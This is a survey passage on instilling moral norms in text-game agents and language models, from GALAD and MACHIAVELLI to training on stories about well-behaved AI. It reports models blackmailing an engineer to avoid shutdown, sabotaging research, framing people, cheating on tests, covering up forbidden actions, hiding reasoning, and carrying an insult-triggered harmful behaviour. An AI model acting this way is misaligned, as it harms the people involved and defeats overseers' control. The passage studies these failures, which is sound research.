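Ammanabrolu and colleagues moved the intervention to the model that proposes commands. Their agent, GALAD, takes its norms from Delphi, the language model trained on moral judgements. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, which made it too slow to run at every step of every game, so the researchers ran it once for each training example and used its judgements to train a generator a hundredth of its size.

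The generator learns from records of people and programs playing text games outside the benchmark. For each recorded command a in context c, ordinary training minimises −log P(a | c), which makes the generator more likely to propose that command in similar scenes. GALAD scales this loss by Delphi's opinion of the command:

L = λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · (−log P(a | c))

P(bad | c, a) is the probability that Delphi assigns to "bad", and λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a 90% probability that stabbing a guard is bad, that example gets a tenth of its usual weight in the generator's training.

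If players in a single scene chose command a with frequency n(a), the loss is smallest when the generator proposes a with a probability proportional to n(a) × (1 − P(bad)). Suppose half the players stab the guard and half open the door, and Delphi gives these commands probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 of being bad. The products are 0.05 and 0.475, so the generator proposes the stabbing about 10% of the time instead of 50%. Policy shaping also multiplies probabilities, but here the multiplication happens before the agent has learned anything and uses the human players' choice frequencies in place of the agent's action probabilities. The sampling method then drops unlikely wordings, so a command with a low probability may never reach the agent.

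The weighting can only help where the records contain a gentler alternative, or where the generator has learned one from similar scenes. If every recorded player stabbed the guard and the generator has learned no alternative elsewhere, it will still propose stabbing him.

After this, GALAD learns by ordinary Q-learning from the game's points. Nothing penalises harm any more, because most harmful commands aren't on offer.

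Ammanabrolu and colleagues reran the earlier agents alongside their own, with five runs per experiment. When measuring harm, they ignored how serious each act was and counted harm to the agent as well as to others. The harm figures below therefore can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Agent | Harm | Completion | Harm per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
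| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| CMPS+, with GALAD's game records | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% | 0.38 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |
| GALAD with Delphi's judgement reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
| GALAD with the true labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

The paper reports that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with CMPS, which matches the table's last column, but the harm itself fell by about 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. The reported 4% gain in task performance is also relative and amounts to 0.14 percentage points over CMPS+.

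GALAD's 15% reduction in average harm relative to CMPS comes almost entirely from *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I*. Across the 25 games, GALAD did less harm than CMPS in 12, more in 12, and the same in one. It would be hard to predict from these results which of the two would do less harm in another game.

The comparison with CMPS+ is fairer and favours GALAD more. CMPS+ is CMPS with a generator trained on the same game records as GALAD's, without Delphi's weighting. The extra records helped it make progress but raised its harm by 46% over plain CMPS, because they taught it more of what players do, including stealing and killing. GALAD did 42% less harm than CMPS+ after learning from the same records. But GALAD also used a much larger source of norms, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of filtering early from that of using Delphi.

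GALAD with policy shaping comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. It kept the filtered list and added a smaller version of Delphi to penalise the remaining options, but did no better than GALAD alone. Reward shaping did worse, with completion down by a third and harm up. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute this to optimising for norms and points at once during training, which makes learning noisier. An agent that never gets harmful options has only the points to learn from.

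Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the earlier result that reward shaping did not lower CALM's completion. The penalty may explain the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted a fixed 0.5 from flagged actions only. Ammanabrolu and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to how unacceptable each action seemed, so nearly every step would have carried a small penalty. Removing the threshold had already hurt CMPS in the same way. Testing GALAD with a fixed penalty would show whether the two aims conflict or the scores are just noisy.

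The reversed agent trained its generator to favour the commands that Delphi condemned. It did about as much harm as CMPS+ and slightly less than plain CALM, perhaps because ordinary play is already harmful. It also completed less of the games than GALAD, and Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude from this that kindness is sometimes necessary for progress. That may be true in some games, but the gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the reversed agent completed slightly more than CMPS.

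### How far people share the labels

All these harm scores depend on the students' labels. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues checked the labels for 210 situations, crowd workers agreed with only 67% of them. One reason may be that the workers had seen what led up to each act, while the labels don't depend on context. Breaking into a house, for example, is always labeled as bad.

The workers didn't agree very firmly with one another either. Two of them gave the same answer 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.30:

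α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The workers' observed disagreement was 17%, so an alpha of 0.30 implies that chance disagreement would be about 24%. If there were only two possible answers, it would be that low only if about 86% of all answers were the same. Much of the agreement therefore reflects one very common answer, and the workers agreed much less about which cases were exceptions.

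The agent with the true labels is therefore the best possible agent by the students' standard, but not necessarily by anyone else's. A reduction from 2.35 to 1.26 is large enough that people would probably notice some improvement. A difference as small as the one between 1.33 and 1.26 means little when one label in three is disputed.

### MACHIAVELLI and steering after training

In 2023 Pan and colleagues released a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, built from 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent reads a passage and picks one of several written options, so it doesn't have to generate commands. The labels are more detailed than Jiminy Cricket's and cover thirteen kinds of violation, including killing, stealing, deception and spying, as well as the pursuit of power and harm to other characters' well-being.

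Pan and colleagues gave their agent an artificial conscience that, like CMPS, subtracts a penalty from the Q-value of any action a classifier flags. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) notes that the resulting agent behaved better in ten categories but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. One reason it suggests is that a game may require bad means for a decent end, as when a detective must trespass to investigate.

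*Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the 2025 paper that adds the advice only after training, replaces the single conscience with a separate classifier for each kind of violation. The agent first learns to maximise points. Then, whenever it has to choose, the program mixes the agent's probabilities with those of a classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

P_classifier comes from a softmax that gives higher probability to the options least likely to contain the violation, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the classifier's weight. A designer can choose which violation to discourage and how strongly, without retraining the agent.

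Although the paper cites Griffith and colleagues for this rule, theirs multiplies the probabilities and this one averages them. Suppose the agent would kill a rival with probability 0.9 and walk away with probability 0.1, and the classifier gives the two options 0.02 and 0.98. Multiplying and rescaling leaves a 16% chance of killing, while averaging with α at 0.5 leaves 46%. Averaging at this setting is equivalent to choosing at random, with equal odds at every step, whether to follow the agent's policy or the classifier's, and the classifier's policy doesn't reflect any knowledge of how to play the game.

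The results for ten test games show the drawback of steering. Violations are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100. For the agents steered after training and the one with true labels, the killing column gives results for the agent steered against killing, and the deception column for the agent steered against deception. For these agents, "all violations" is an average over the differently steered agents.

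| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

Steering after training, which the paper presents as the better method, reduced killing more than the conscience did. With α at 1, steering cut killing to half the random agent's level, while the conscience cut it only to about the random agent's level. Across all violations, however, the conscience had the better trade-off. It removed about 90% of the violations that training on points had added and kept 93% of the points. Steering with α at 0.5 removed only slightly more violations and lost nearly half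 of the points, and with α at 1 the agent played no better than chance.

Steering against one violation can also encourage another. Killing and physical harm rose and fell together, but the options that avoided them often involved deception or spying, which the games offer as milder alternatives, so forbidding only killing may make an agent more deceitful. The method also works in reverse. When agents trained with a conscience were steered back toward violations, they killed and deceived nearly as much as agents trained without one.

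The classifiers were right 89% of the time on average and caught 90% of the violations in games they hadn't trained on. These figures overstate how well they work, because violations are rare. For killing, there were about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with average scores would catch 90 of the killings but raise about 2,200 false alarms, so only one flagged option in 25 would involve a killing. It would mostly block harmless options if it were used to ban them, as in CMPS. Here the classifiers only have to rank the few options in each scene, and they evidently do this well enough to halve the killings.

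### Language models in the same games

Agents like CALM and GALAD are now obsolete as players. In the revised version of *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 24.9% of the points in 54 human-written text games within 100 steps and 66.9% within 500. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 20.0% and 57.0%. CALM and its successors earned under 4% in 100-step episodes. The games and scoring were different, and CALM started partway through its games, but the gap is far too wide for these differences to explain.

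Some of this progress comes from memorized solutions. On the first move of *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think earlier models had often memorized the solutions too, but lost their place after the first unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovers. Memorization complicates any test of norms in these games, because a model that follows a remembered solution will steal where the solution requires it, and may have learned from the same source that the theft has no bad consequences.

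*TALES* doesn't measure harm, but *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used the Jiminy Cricket labels to do so when testing language models on the 25 Infocom games. It allowed 500 steps, let models return to earlier saved positions, and measured progress by plot milestones instead of points. GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through on average without hints and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. Its harm score was 17.2 without the booklets and 21.8 with them.

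GPT-5's harm score of 17.2 over 500 steps is about 0.034 per step, while CALM's 3.13 over at most 100 steps is about 0.031. These figures give no sign that GPT-5 did less harm per step than an agent trained only on points. However, the two studies may count harm somewhat differently, and a model that can return to a saved position may try actions it would otherwise avoid. GPT-5 also got much further, and the later parts of the games involve more harm that a player can't avoid.

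Comparisons within Phan and colleagues' results are more reliable. Without hints, o3 and Grok 4 made almost the same progress (30.9% and 31.2%), but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4, over 60% higher than o3's 18.7. So models of similar ability can differ considerably in how much harm they do.

Hendrycks and colleagues built these games to develop better consciences for agents, but researchers now also use them to measure the norms a model already has, with no separate classifier to steer it. *DecodingTrust* (2023) used scenes from the games to test whether GPT models could recognise an immoral act. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from *TextQuests* among the six tests in a risk index for frontier models.

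Those norms can come from training unrelated to games. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations about subjects like health, law and business, in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including MACHIAVELLI, than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. In another experiment, training on health conversations alone improved results on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects.

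A normative prior was supposed to provide this kind of transfer, but here the agent achieved it without consulting a second model or using a formula to combine two signals. The training rewarded good conduct directly, so the policy itself learned the norms. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues started with a model that had already learned a great deal about human conduct from text, whereas CALM and the clerk in the post office had not.

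### What the stories contributed

Nobody has tried the comic-trained classifier in these longer games. The norms in CMPS came from ETHICS, a collection of labelled situations, so its success is some evidence about normative priors in general but not about stories as their source.

GALAD is partly connected to stories through Delphi, whose training data combine five collections, including *Moral Stories* and ETHICS, which CMPS also used. *Moral Stories* has 12,000 stories among Delphi's 1.7 million judgements, so it can have supplied only a small part of what Delphi learned. It might have contributed more than its size suggests, because it pairs good and bad ways of reaching the same goal, a choice that agents face repeatedly in these games. Settling this would require testing a version of Delphi trained without *Moral Stories*, which Ammanabrolu and colleagues didn't do.

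Narrative also entered GALAD through the game records that trained its generator. The records describe, in order, what a character saw and did, much like the plots that trained Quixote. They had the same defect as the bank-robbery stories, because they taught the agent what people typically do, including stealing. The higher harm score of CMPS+ shows the effect of learning from these records with only a weak conscience as a check. GALAD drew its possible actions from the records and used Delphi to judge those actions.

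The classifiers in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* come closest to norms learned from stories. They were trained on scenes from interactive fiction and classified scenes from new games more accurately than the comic-trained BERT classified *Plotto* or science fiction. But people had labelled each training scene individually, and the new games shared the training games' genre and labels, so the classifiers had to generalize much less than a model trained on a children's comic and applied to a bank robbery.

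## Using stories to train language models themselves

Most of the agents described so far took their norms from a separate program that judged their actions. When the agent is itself a language model, researchers can also train it directly on stories, which changes the weights that produce its behaviour. The first attempt to apply the comic to a language model only partly did this, because it still used a classifier as the judge.

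### Rewarding GPT-2 for normative sentences

In 2020, Peng and colleagues used normative classifiers to retrain GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. They took a small version with 117 million parameters and first trained three copies of it, on *Plotto*, on the science-fiction summaries and on ROCstories, so that each copy wrote like its source. Each copy then received sentences from its source and wrote a next sentence, which a classifier labelled normative (C = 1) or non-normative (C = 0). The label entered the loss:

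loss(s) = ℓ(s) + ρβ(1 − C(s)) · ℓ(s)

Here ℓ(s) is GPT-2's ordinary training loss for the sentence, the average negative log probability it gives each correct word. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β shrinks by 0.05 with each round of training. The loss stays the same for a normative sentence, but with ρ at 1 and β at 0.95, a non-normative sentence's loss increases from 3 to 5.85. The formula includes the ordinary loss to keep GPT-2 from starting to produce incoherent fragments.

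The effect of the larger loss depends on which words count as correct. If they are the words of the next sentence in the source, a bad continuation pushes GPT-2 harder toward what a human author wrote. If they are GPT-2's own words, the larger loss makes the bad sentence more likely. The paper calls the correct words the "ground truth" without specifying which these are, but the results fit the first reading better.

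To measure the effect, the researchers had 70 crowd workers label sentences written before and after this training. At least three workers labelled each sentence, and the majority decided its final label.

| Source | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Reduction according to people | Reduction according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 58% | 23% | 61% | 59% |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | 27% | 27% |
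| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | 31% | 55% |

The human labels are more reliable than the classifier's, because GPT-2 was trained to satisfy the classifier. On science fiction, the classifier's labels showed a much larger improvement than the human labels did, so GPT-2 may have learned to write some sentences that only the classifier labels as acceptable. The *Plotto* result comes from about 50 sentences per model, and a drop of that size is barely distinguishable from chance.

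None of the three results isolates the comic's contribution, because the ROCstories classifier was never trained on the comic and the other two were trained further on labels from *Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries. The method also works with classifiers that have nothing to do with norms. Peng and colleagues made GPT-2 abusive by training it on toxic comments, then used a toxicity classifier to cut its toxic output from 57% to 31%.

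GPT-2 learned only to describe bad behaviour less often, which Peng and colleagues compare to teaching a model to censor itself. Learning to avoid writing about robberies doesn't teach a model whether to commit one, and it makes the model's crime stories less interesting. Al Nahian and colleagues' text-game agents, which have to act rather than write, generally struggled to learn this way. This may be because GPT-2 could already write fluently and the ordinary loss kept it close to its starting point, whereas the game agents started with no skill to preserve.

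### Stories about a well-behaved AI

Five years later, language models were acting on their own. In one test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model handling email discovers that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him. Other tests give the model an opportunity to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Like the pharmacy errand, these fictional situations involve a goal and a shortcut that people would condemn.

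*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to stories. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its initial training text. On this account, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, which it probably learned from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

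If bad examples in fiction contributed to the problem, better fiction might help. The researchers gave a language model Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and had it write stories about an AI that acts accordingly. The stories didn't target blackmail or the other tests. They trained a base model, one with no chat training yet, on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this fiction and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained without the stories. The stories alone reduced misconduct significantly.

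In a second experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to a larger collection of documents about the constitution. In these stories, the AI shows what they call good "mental health" by setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes its thoughts. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. With a large collection of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

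The second experiment is harder to interpret because the model trained on stories also trained on more text, and adding more constitution documents lowers the blackmail rate too. A fairer comparison would have replaced the stories with an equal amount of constitution documents. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

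In 2016, Riedl and Harrison hoped stories would supply values that nobody could list in full. Anthropic instead wrote its principles down first, in a constitution, and used stories to convey them to the model being trained. A norm missing from the constitution therefore gets into the stories only if the model writing them adds it. That model may well do so, since it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but the experiments don't test this.

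### Practising on the test and giving advice

An alternative to training on stories is to train the model on situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on replies in which the AI refrained from doing so. The table gives the average misconduct rate on the tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing.

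| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Replies that resist a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar replies that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those replies | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone improved the model surprisingly little, even when the situations were very similar to the test. Training on replies that explained the behaviour worked much better. The advice in the last row worked as well as the largest set of practice scenarios with about 1/28 of the text, even though the user faces the dilemma in these conversations and the AI only discusses it. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution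 more closely, the rate was 19%.

The practice scenarios lowered misconduct on the tests they resembled, but not on a separate set of automated audits covering a broader range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios.

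These figures are not directly comparable, so they do not show that advice works better than stories. The fall from 65% to 19% is for blackmail alone, in a base model with only a little chat training. The fall from 22% to 1% is an average over three tests, in a model that had already completed its normal training.

### Good and bad AIs in the training text

If fiction about bad AIs makes models worse, removing it should help and adding more should do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differ only in what that text contains about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers added documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI makes the right decision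 in one model's added documents and the wrong decision in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers, passages of science fiction and film plots.

The models then answered thousands of two-option questions, such as whether they would design their successor to follow the developers' goals or their own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The questions fall into two groups, and the researchers had generated the documents from only the first. The last column gives results for the first group after chat training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

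| Text about AI | Questions used for the documents | New questions | After chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit extended to new questions and persisted after chat training. Bad examples did slight harm at first but, puzzlingly, the model trained on them gave fewer bad answers after chat training than the model trained on ordinary text. When the researchers added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, the rate of bad answers rose to between 67% and 74%, and chat training reduced it only to about 42%. The order of training evidently matters, though with one run per model, some of these differences could be due to chance.

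The paper also tested two collections of longer fiction, and both did much worse than the short documents. One contained 5,219 texts based on public-domain fiction and rewritten to include a good AI, for example a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 new stories about a virtuous non-human character. The paper suggests that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a question about its own successor.

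However, the short documents had an unfair advantage because they covered the same kinds of dilemma as the test, so the comparison can't separate the effect of form from that of subject. Kutasov and colleagues' stories helped even though they didn't cover the test situations either, but the models were much more capable.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. (Midtraining comes between the initial training and the training that turns a model into an assistant.) The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of bad ones and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about maths, coding and related questions through reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

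On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents generally behaved similarly, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In one test, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good ones. When the models had to act, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three copies were indistinguishable on average.

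OpenAI suggests that any writing about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. If so, part of the benefit of stories about well-behaved AIs may come from their subject rather than from how the AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a model on stories about badly behaved AIs, which would have been the most direct test of this.

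### When later training points elsewhere

Whether the effect lasts seems to depend on what the model learns next. Kutasov and colleagues trained small Claude models on constitution documents, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. That is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning promoted the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect of the stories alone would last.

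Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when the later training contradicts the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote documents about AIs that follow a fair but sometimes expensive charter when making these assignments. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of these documents, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price always favoured the same crew. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

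The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the cheapest crew won, contrary to the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

The documents were also weak at teaching rules that the examples never demonstrated. In this experiment, every example followed the charter, but none involved two of its seven clauses. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Compliance rose less when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these clauses with general descriptions. This is discouraging for normative priors, which are meant to cover situations that nobody has demonstrated.

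The documents a model trains on affect how it interprets ambiguous examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that two models with identical later training can end up with different values, depending on how earlier documents explained the behaviour they were learning. In a post on the same method, Anthropic compared models trained on 1,250 to 80,000 examples of good conduct. Models that had first trained on explanatory documents misbehaved less at every number of examples tested. Baines and colleagues found the same kind of influence when their examples fitted both motives, but it mostly disappeared once a few examples pointed clearly to one.

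These results make it easier to reconcile *Teaching Claude Why* with a more pessimistic assessment from the same company. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted in December, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training frequently generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attempted hacks against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

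Both can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation. Training on practice scenarios improved behaviour little outside the tests those scenarios resembled. Stories and advice generalised better, but a blackmail rate of 19% is still high, and even a rate near zero covers only the situations tested. Most of their experiments also used older models. Newer models undergo a lot of reinforcement learning on solving tasks, and if some of it rewards cheating, the lesson of Baines and colleagues' 164 examples applies. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages it.

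### A separate judge or trained-in stories

A separate classifier is easier to inspect than a language model because researchers can publish its score for every command, as Al Nahian and colleagues did. Researchers can't list a language model's norms this way, and asking the model about them can give misleading answers. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time gave similar answers about it in conversation.

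Testing behaviour is more reliable, but only if the tests include the circumstances that trigger the harmful behaviour. *Story Imprinting* trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of these, a helpful character responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. It never gave harmful advice to polite users, so testing it only with them would have missed the problem.

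Another option is to read the model's reasoning as it works, but Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2, a recent Claude model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A classifier is also easier to replace, as long as it stays outside the agent. The steered Machiavellian agents needed no retraining when their designers changed the classifier. Peng and colleagues used their classifier to train GPT-2, so changing the classifier would mean training GPT-2 again. *Alignment Pretraining* puts the cost of building one of its models from scratch at about $35,000, and the companies' own models are far larger. It also found that documents added in the last 1% of the initial training produced most of the effect, which makes revisions much cheaper. But if so little late training can install a norm, the norm may also be easy to remove.

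Training a model on stories has an advantage when a norm depends on context, which the comic-trained classifier couldn't take into account. The sabotage experiment shows that a model can learn from stories to behave differently after an insult. The behavior it learned was bad, but stories could presumably also teach a good conditional norm, such as leaving with the medicine only after paying.

Stories can also convey attitudes that a description of someone's actions leaves out. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets and also comforted people in distress. They never said which task they enjoyed, but their body language hinted at it. After training on these stories, the model had to choose between the two kinds of task. It chose spreadsheets 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like them, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them,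 and 43% if the stories were neutral. A classifier judging only what the characters did would have scored them all as helpful.

This sensitivity to character is relevant to an old problem with learning from fiction, where villains are common. *Story Imprinting* also trained models on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The trained assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. An assistant trained directly on *Goofus and Gallant* might therefore pick up Gallant's habits more than Goofus's, even without labels, though none of these studies tested this.

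That protection is limited. When the researchers instructed the assistant to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one, so the model had learned both habits. The protection also fails when a likeable character does something wrong, as the sabotage stories show. Even details with no moral relevance can affect which characters the assistant resembles. Assistants showed a habit in 49.6% of conversations when the characters who had it owned mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities, and in 21.7% when the universities were less prestigious.

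The evidence that reasons help is strongest for advice and ethical explanations, where Kutasov and colleagues compared replies with and without reasons. They believe stories work partly because narration can give a character's reasons, but they didn't compare the stories with versions that left those reasons out.

Developers can combine a judge with stories. Kutasov and colleagues had a model score each document they generated for consistency with the constitution, and trained on only the best. The judge no longer runs while the agent acts, but its mistakes can still reach the agent through the text it approves. When the researchers used an existing model of human preferences to select replies for the practice scenarios, the result was worse than the 15% they got by checking only that the AI had resisted temptation. They think the preference model was bad at judging how an AI should behave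 in such situations.
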